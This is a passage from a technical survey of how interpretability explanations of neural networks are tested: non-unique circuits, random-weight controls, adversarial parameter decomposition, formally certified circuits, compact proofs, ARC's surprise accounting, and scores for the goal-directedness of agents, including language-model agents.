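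The study concludes that different circuits are not enough evidence of different mechanisms, and that no single circuit should count as *the* mechanism. Its results show that the search is unstable and that several circuits can work equally well, but they don't settle whether the model has several independent pathways, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* holds. The method includes or excludes each connection at all token positions at once, so it would miss mechanisms that use the same connections at different positions.

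In other cases, different circuits seem to reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found that each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. The number of alternative explanations may also depend on the question the model is asked. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

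### Random circuits and untrained networks

Each of the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This shows that not just any set of that size would perform as well. The test is fairly easy to pass, because the random sets didn't have to form connected paths, and some may have had no route from input to output. It also can't be used to choose between two good circuits, since both will beat the random sets.

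Untrained networks provide a control for an interpretability method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for chance findings, so some regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods can likewise find convincing explanations in networks with random weights.

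To check for this, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with randomized weights, then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 20 random copies match the trained network's score, *p* is 4/21, or 0.19, and the finding could easily be an artifact.

The researchers tried this on probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 untrained copies with random weights. An untrained network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn which words go with good reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies. With 20 copies,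 *p* can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, so no result could stay below 0.05 after correcting for testing a dozen layers. A test with that correction would need many more copies.

This control would reject the alignments that flexible maps found on the IOI task, since untrained models scored just as well. It might not catch a parasite feature, which can rely on a direction that the network acquired in training. Méloux and colleagues call the control a very low bar and propose something broader, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors. An explanation *e* then has an expected error of

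*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest *L*, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several candidates fit, the researcher should report all of them, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

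For example, take the earlier case of two heads, A and B, that can each supply the right answer alone. Three rival explanations make these predictions:

| Intervention | Actual result | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Ablate both | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ablate A | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
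| Ablate B | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

A researcher who makes only the first two checks can't choose between the explanations, but adding the other two rules out all but one. Sometimes, then, several explanations pass because too few experiments were run, although a large network has far too many possible interventions to try them all.

### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

Many researchers hope to discover the algorithm that a network actually uses. For them, finding an incompatible explanation that passes the same test undermines the original, because the test gives no reason to prefer either one. The problem is also practical, because explanations that agree on every input tested so far may disagree on new ones, and the choice between them then depends on which one the search happened to find.

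Others take the pragmatic view that an explanation is a tool for predicting and controlling a system. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. They also recount a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics showed that its interventions could work through pathways dormant in normal use, and defenders replied that the method still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behavior.

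The comparison with physics holds only if the explanations agree on every intervention that matters. The two formulations of mechanics are provably equivalent where both apply, but two circuits have usually been shown to agree only under one kind of ablation and on one set of prompts. For example, the hypotheses "only A matters" and "only B matters" can seem equivalent if nobody has tested them by ablating A alone.

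The pragmatic view suits someone who wants to steer a model, or predict the effect of an edit, on inputs like those already tested. Any explanation that works reliably for this purpose is enough, and even a parasite feature can change a verb. The view is a poor fit for someone trying to disable a capability, since another circuit may still provide it. It is also a poor fit for an auditor asking whether a model's decisions depend on gender, since a parasite feature could suggest that they do when they don't. Nor can it support a claim that an account is complete. The same difficulty arises for agents, because several objectives can fit one agent's behavior. These uses don't always require a unique explanation. If every explanation that survives testing implies that the model ignores gender, the auditor doesn't need to know which is right, but does need some assurance that the search included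 explanations in which the model uses gender.

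## Rare inputs, worst cases and proofs

Most of the scores described so far are averages, so an auditor can't rely on them for assurance about every input. Suppose a mechanism is active on 1 input in 1,000 and a hypothesis explains everything except that mechanism. If every input counts equally, the hypothesis still covers 99.9% of the behavior. A test on 1,000 random prompts also has a 37% chance of missing the mechanism entirely.

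Adding more test inputs is a slow way to rule out rare failures. If a failure has probability *p* on each input, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it is about 0.03%, a rate that would produce 300,000 failures in a billion decisions. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure, all drawn from the same distribution as the real inputs.

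### When the inputs shift

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about explanations that look good on the usual inputs and fail on slightly different ones. Li writes about models for business data, such as credit scores, but the argument applies to any model and any simplified version of it. It uses these terms:

- *P* is the usual distribution of inputs and right answers, and every loss lies between 0 and *B*.
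- On *P*, the average losses of the model and the explanation differ by at most *ε*₀.
- *A* is a region of inputs where the explanation's loss exceeds the model's by at least *δ* on average.
- The shifted distribution draws an input from *A* with probability *λ* and from *P* otherwise.

On the shifted distribution,

explanation's loss − model's loss ≥ *λδ* − *ε*₀

The proof uses a weighted average. The inputs from *A* contribute at least *λδ* to the difference, and the rest lower it by at most *ε*₀.

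For example, suppose each answer scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and *A* contains 1 input in 1,000. The model is always right on *A*, the explanation is always wrong there, and the two agree on all other inputs. Then *ε*₀ is 0.001 and *δ* is 1. If the share of inputs from *A* rises to 5%, the explanation's error rate exceeds the model's by at least 4.9 percentage points, up from 0.1.

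The theorem assumes that a region like *A* exists. Li argues that any explanation simpler than the model it explains must differ from that model on some inputs, but those differences don't have to raise the loss. The theorem also guarantees nothing unless *δ* is larger than *ε*₀. In the example, the shift is modest in that it replaces only 5% of the inputs, but it makes inputs from *A* about 51 times as common.

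Li recommends combining many good explanations instead of relying on one. But the combination is still a simplified model, so the theorem also applies to it if it is itself wrong in some region.

### Searching for the most damaging ablation

Researchers can also look for the cases where a hypothesis does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* did this by searching over inputs to the IOI circuit. Unlike the sparse autoencoders described earlier, parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights rather than its activations. It looks for the worst case by searching over ablations instead of inputs.

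The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices plus a small remainder:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *Δ*

Each piece *uv*ᵀ reads one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction in its output. For every token, a separately trained network gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The experimenter may run the piece at any strength from *g* to 1, so a piece with an importance of 0 can be off, fully on or anywhere in between. The model's output should stay about the same for *every* permitted combination of strengths.

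This is stricter than ablating everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that ablates them together could treat both as irrelevant. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so parameter decomposition has to count both as important.

The stricter test also rules out a lookup table, in which each training input has its own invented piece that reproduces the model's output on that input alone. Each piece would match the model perfectly with all the others off, but turning some of them back on would disrupt the match.

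Nobody can test every combination of strengths, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used random ones during training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary that uses gradients to find the strengths that do the most damage. This version, called VPD, found about 10,000 working pieces in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of them matter for any one token.

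The last column of the table gives the share of the model's training after which it had the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

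OpenAI's autoencoder recovered 10% of GPT-4's compute when it replaced a single layer, while VPD replaced every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to and from activations. But GPT-4 is much larger than the model VPD was applied to, and the comparison assumes that both models were trained about equally efficiently.

Adversarially chosen strengths do much more damage than random ones. The KL divergence from the intact model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore change the output drastically, and a better search might find worse ones.

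Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every attack. An adversary can combine tiny stray effects from many unused pieces, so demanding complete robustness could exclude explanations that most people would accept. They haven't settled on a threshold, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations someone would realistically make. That standard is sensible for editing a model, but it gives weaker support to a claim of completeness, because the claim would then depend on which ablations someone considers realistic.

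### Certifying a circuit over a region

A search can show that the worst case is at least a certain size. To show that it is *no larger* than some limit, researchers use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to find circuits in image classifiers. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that receives a single image, then ask the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance:

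|*f*(circuit, *z*) − *f*(network, *z*)| ≤ *δ* for every *z* in the region

Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm but checked the bound only on sample images. The components are neurons in the first row and, in the other rows, filters, which detect small visual patterns. Sizes are averages.

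| Task | Components in network | Size, sample-based circuit | Sample-based circuits that meet the bound across the region | Size, certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

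The sample-based search takes less than a second. Certification takes far longer but adds only a few components to the circuit. Most circuits that pass on the samples fail on some nearby input.

The regions are small, however. Each circuit is certified only for inputs close to three images, and for the digit images each pixel value can change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, the guarantee covered more inputs, but the average certified circuit grew to include nearly all the neurons (28.8 of 31).

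A second type of certificate keeps the images fixed and varies the replacement values. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every set of activations that the complement could have on any input in the region. This avoids the choice between zeros and means. On the digits, only 58% of circuits found with zero ablation and 56% found with mean ablation met this standard. The certified circuits were slightly smaller, at 17 neurons. On the small photographs, they kept 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each.

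Removing components one at a time can stop too early, because two components may cancel out, so that removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both doesn't. Hadad and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if the certificate covers both inputs and replacement values and certain conditions hold, because adding a component then never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. When the algorithm ends, removing any group of the remaining components would therefore break the circuit. One condition is that activations from different inputs can always combine into a state that some input in the region produces. Real networks may rarely satisfy it, since a neuron's value usually depends closely on the others in its layer.

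*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit search will return the same circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset. This addresses the instability of circuit searches, but a stable circuit could still match the model poorly.

Because verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify GPT-2 one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms, collect the resulting activations at a layer, and bound the error of a sparse autoencoder on every blend of those activations. At layer 1, they prove that no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than 1, which is about as much as the synonyms can change the activations. The bounds are larger at later layers, and the actual errors they found there using attacks were larger too.

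Training the layer-6 autoencoder to be easier to verify cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 under such rewording. They think the cause may be GPT-2 itself, since its next-word prediction changes in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced with a synonym, and an accurate description of an unstable model will also be unstable.

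*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies narrower claims about attention, such as the claim that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same throughout a neighborhood of one input.

### Compact proofs

If a model and its task are small enough, researchers can prove claims about the model's behavior on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each model has one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

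A proof in this setting has two parts. The first is a calculation that takes the model's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. Gross and colleagues used what they had learned about the mechanism to shorten it. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next smaller one, and it copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

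They also proved that such a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. For (5, 20, 61, 12), the simpler sequences have 61 as their largest number, end in 12 and use at most one of 5 and 20, such as (5, 5, 61, 12) and (20, 20, 61, 12). The calculation then has to handle only three different numbers at a time, and shorter proofs handle two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
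|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than 5 points lower. Making it another 16 times shorter lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points, because anything left uncomputed must be assumed to take its worst possible value. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Optimal ablation instead sets the unexplained parts to the least harmful constant.

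The last two rows show how understanding can tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose two terms in the calculation both depend on the largest number. The cruder proof finds the worst case for each term separately, so its bound may combine a largest number of 10 in one term with a largest number of 60 in the other, which is impossible. The better proof first moves most of the shared dependence into one term, which the researchers can do because they know which terms barely change with the other numbers.

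Among proofs of the same length, the bound was also tighter for models that fit the simple description of attention more closely. A bound can therefore be used to score an explanation, although a low bound may result from a clumsy proof based on a correct explanation.

Unexplained errors are the main obstacle to applying this to larger models. If 100 error terms are each 0.1 or −0.1 and their signs are unrelated, their sum is typically about 1 in size. The worst case is 10, and a proof must assume 10 unless someone can show that the errors partly cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guaranteed accuracy useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate.

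*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to networks that learn operations such as combining two symmetries of a shape. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

Those proofs still had to be written by hand for each model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers. The proof bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer:

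error at layer *l* ≤ *K* × (error at the previous layer) + new error at layer *l*

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If every layer can triple a difference, an error of 0.01 may grow to 66 after eight layers. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, even one with only 33 million parameters.

Part of the new error occurs because several features affect the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reduces it by training the crosscoder so that one feature dominates each neuron. In the layer it examined most closely, keeping only the dominant features preserved 63% of the loss that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% after standard training.

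### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proving an absence of structure is too hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that estimate.

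ARC wants explanations of neural networks to work the same way. A heuristic explanation treats parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and it gives a best estimate that later discoveries can change. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were.

To judge such an explanation, ARC adds up two quantities:

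total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences it relies on, and the remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behavior still is given the explanation. Both are in bits. An event with probability *q* has a surprise of log₂(1/*q*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

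| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for 3 of its 4 possible inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the second row, specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. Each TRUE then has a probability of 3/4, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits. The final explanation is also a proof, because a statement or its negation is always true.

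This suggests a definition of a finished explanation. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior, and if the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In the example, the designer chose the top half at random and copied its negation into the bottom half, so there was no other pattern to find. If a network has memorized some facts and no explanation has a lower total surprise, a lookup table is a good enough explanation.

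The accounting can also help with untested inputs. Suppose someone had tried only 54 of the 256 inputs and seen TRUE every time. The total would be 54 bits with no explanation and 23.4 with the OR-gate explanation. The full explanation still takes 23 bits, so it is already the best of the four, and it determines the output on the other 202 inputs. The sampling bound alone would still allow a failure rate of about 5% after 54 tests without a failure.

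To apply this to a trained network, someone would have to decide what counts as a coincidence. Assigning 1 bit to the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely, and there is no obvious equivalent assumption for the weights of a transformer. It would also be hard to measure how much optimization training had applied to one behavior.

ARC has since adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs, as described in its *Competing with sampling*. ARC conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the group's work, reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of very rare outputs. The theoretical work has since moved to simple networks with random weights. Eventually,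 ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

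## Which behavior counts as goal-directed

A claim to explain all of an agent's goal-directed behavior needs a rule for which behavior counts as goal-directed. If only deliberate planning counts, the rule excludes habits, which may still do much of what a goal would require. But almost all behavior, even random movement, would count under a rule that includes anything a goal could explain.

### Agents and devices

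The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict it. He called this taking the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An observer who takes the physical stance instead predicts the system from its makeup and the laws of physics.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "the stone wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that picks moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short.

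They turn the comparison into a calculation. A device description maps inputs directly to actions. An agent description names a utility function, which assigns a score to outcomes, and assumes that the system mostly takes the best actions for it. Starting from even odds,

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / (P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device))

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four colored balloons, which were the possible goals. For the possible devices, each move depended on the previous move and whatever lay directly ahead. The table gives the negative log probability of each path in nats, so a lower number means a better description.

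| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Toward magenta, then to green | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The calculation rates the random path as 92% likely to be a device, but both descriptions fit the path worse than guessing uniformly among four moves, which would score 138.6. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because the calculation allowed agents to switch goals. Without that allowance, the agent score is 92.14 and the device description scores better.

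### Does the action stop when its outcome loses value?

Psychologists test whether a behavior is goal-directed by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behavior changes too. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of research on goal-directed behavior, bases its definition on two such tests. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the reward unattractive, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill. In contingency degradation, the experimenter gives the reward whether or not the animal acts. A goal-directed action becomes less frequent in both tests, while a habit continues.

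Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group had two days on the final training schedule and the other had seven. Before one test, each mouse drank freely of the flavor it had worked for. Before another, it drank the other flavor, to control for simply being full. The researchers then counted lever presses for ten minutes without giving any reward, and calculated

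devaluation index = presses when devalued / (presses when devalued + presses when still valued)

A mouse that presses 20 times in the devalued test and 60 times in the other scores 0.25, and one that presses equally in both scores 0.5. The mice trained for two days pressed much less for the devalued flavor, while those trained for seven days pressed about equally in both tests. In another test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each lever press restarted the wait. The mice trained for seven days kept pressing and got fewer drinks.

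The test can also misclassify goal-directed behavior as habit. In earlier studies, people who had eaten their fill of a snack often kept pressing a key to earn more of it, and some researchers interpreted this as habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of them still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead, and told 107 participants after training that collecting gold would now cost them. Most stopped pressing for gold, and three days of training produced no more habits than one day. Habit-like pressing was more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions. In a reanalysis of data from two of the snack studies, habit-like pressing again depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

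When an individual keeps performing an action after an experimenter tries to devalue its outcome, the action is a habit only if the outcome lost its value for that individual. This makes the test hard to apply to an AI agent with unknown objectives, because the experimenter must know what the agent values before devaluing it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better someone could predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing uniformly.

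A single mistake would refute the hypothesis that an agent always takes the best action. MEG therefore uses a soft-optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For one decision, the soft-optimal policy is

P_β(*d*) = exp(β*U*(*d*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d*′))

Here *U*(*d*) is the expected utility of action *d*, and the sum runs over all available actions. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. When β is 0, the agent acts at random, and when β is large, it almost always takes the best action. Among all policies with the same average utility, this one is the most random (has the maximum entropy), so using it adds no assumptions about the agent beyond how well it does.

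The score for a policy π uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of the average, under π, of Σ [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/number of actions)]

The sum covers all the agent's decisions. Suppose a mouse can see which of two exits has cheese and takes that exit 90% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1.

| β | Predicted chance of taking the cheese exit | Advantage over a uniform guess (nats) |
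|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.69 | 80% | 0.331 |
| 1.10 | 90% | 0.368 |
| 2.30 | 99% | 0.224 |
| ∞ | 100% | −∞ |

The best prediction matches the mouse's real success rate of 90%. Its average log probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with −0.693 for a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.368. A mouse that always took the cheese would score 0.693, the maximum for a choice between two actions. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, the mouse succeeds 80% of the time, which gives a score of 0.19.

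Multiplying every utility by 2 leaves the score unchanged, because the best β halves. An agent that can't affect an outcome scores 0 for it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.368, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that a researcher could give such scores a minus sign.

If the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. For example, a researcher who suspects only that the mouse cares about cheese considers whether the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent.

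### Computing the score over many steps

MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action. An action's value must now include its later consequences:

*Q*ₜ(*s*, *d*) = average of [*U*ₜ + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β*Q*ₜ₊₁(*s*′, *d*′))]

The logarithm acts as a softened maximum over the actions *d*′ available in the next state *s*′. With a known utility function, the algorithm works as follows:

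1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Calculate *Q* from the last step back to the first, and convert it into action probabilities with the soft-optimal formula.
3. Compare the average utility that the real agent earns with the average that the soft-optimal policy earns. Raise β if the agent earns more, and lower it if the agent earns less.
4. Repeat until the two averages match, then compute the score.

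In the mouse example, the real average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The soft-optimal average is 0 when β is 0 and rises to 0.8 when β is 1.10. The search for β always moves toward the best value. When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts that function and may settle on one that isn't the best, so its result is only a lower bound.

The researchers tested both versions on a small grid where an agent moves along the edge of a cliff toward a goal square, and wind sometimes pushes it. The agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They extended the goal to as many as four squares, and separately made some of the agent's moves random. For the version with an unknown utility function, they searched for one using a small neural network that assigns a utility to each position.

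| Agent's policy | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

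With a larger goal, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal. The score for the best function found stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the real reward does. In the first row, the search missed the best function, since it could in principle have found the real reward, which scores about 37.8.

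The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly steep for an agent that still chooses the best move at least 90% of the time. It probably results from assuming a soft-optimal agent, which rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas this agent's random slips are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues instead assume that an agent slips at a constant rate, however serious the mistake, so their model would suit this agent better.

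### Five hard cases

A lookup table that lists the best action for every situation gets the same MEG as a planner with the same policy, because MEG depends only on behavior. Orseau and colleagues' general theory gives a device a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so a short goal gets more weight than a long table. The table also fails the devaluation test unless it has separate entries for when the outcome is worthless. Counting the table as goal-directed is reasonable for predicting an agent in familiar situations, but the devaluation test is more informative for predicting what the agent will do after its circumstances change.

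The overtrained mice press out of a habit that once served a goal. Their pressing fits the goal of getting the drink even after devaluation, so a search over utility functions could identify the drink as their goal when they no longer want it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures prediction only in the situations tested. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from those that merely happened to fit.

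Poor ability causes the opposite error. A mouse that wants the cheese but can't tell where it is will choose exits at random and score 0, the same as a mouse that doesn't care. Devaluation could distinguish the two if the mouse that wants the cheese stopped searching once it was full.

Adding the score for a subgoal to the score for the final goal would inflate the total, because it counts the same behavior twice. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions can affect a final outcome *T* only through an intermediate outcome *S*, the score for *S* is at least as high as the score for *T*. For example, if a mouse can reach cheese only by first getting a key, its score for the key will be at least as high as its score for the cheese.

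Making a subgoal useless can help show whether a model pursues it only as a means to another goal or also for its own sake. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, so most but not all of its pursuit of the key was instrumental. Without the door, about 97% of its moves were still optimal, and 75% of the suboptimal moves went toward the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, which may have led the model to treat the useless key as worth collecting.

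A contrived utility function can fit random behavior. Suppose someone flips a coin 20 times to choose left or right, and a researcher proposes that the agent wanted exactly that sequence. The hypothesis predicts every move and beats a uniform guess by 20 × 0.693 = 13.9 nats. A fresh set of flips would show that it doesn't generalize. A penalty for complexity would also cancel the gain, because specifying the sequence takes 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining utility over outcomes that exclude the agent's own actions. If utility can depend on those actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For the same reason, they warn against scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

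### Why behavior does not settle the objective

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, its utility at each step, from its behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why this has no unique answer. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behavior optimal. Rescaling a reward doesn't change which behavior is optimal. And two different rewards may both make the observed behavior optimal. For example, if a lamp always stands next to the cheese, a mouse that goes there might want either one.

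Another ambiguity arises when an agent takes many steps. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the same behavior is consistent with many reward functions, one for each possible value function (a measure of how good it is to be in each state). For example, giving an agent 5 points for entering a room and taking 5 away for leaving changes the rewards along the way, but not which route through the room is best.

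More varied experiments can narrow the set of possible reward functions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers tasks in which the experimenter adds known rewards to the agent's own. Two reward functions lead to the same optimal behavior in *every* such task only if they differ by a constant. In the mouse example, an experimenter could put a bonus behind the other exit and raise it until the mouse gave up the cheese, which would show how much the mouse valued the cheese.

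This approach needs an agent that acts optimally and an experimenter who can set any task. Arghal and colleagues add that the agent must see its whole environment and generalize perfectly to new ones, and they doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions. A wrong assumption about how the agent chooses can also lead the experimenter to infer the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far an agent may depart from each standard model of behavior before the inferred reward is wrong.

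Researchers can also narrow the possibilities by restricting the class of utility functions, but this changes how much behavior counts as goal-directed. Suppose a mouse always goes left, and the cheese is on the left half the time. The mouse scores 0 if utility can depend only on getting the cheese, but 0.693, the maximum, if utility can depend on where the mouse ends up. On the cliff grid with four goal squares, a similar change of class raised the optimal agent's score from 18.9 to at least 35.4. A narrow class can exclude objectives that nobody thought of, while a very broad one makes almost any behavior count as goal-directed.

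### Separating willingness from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address the problem of poor ability by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities toward a given goal:

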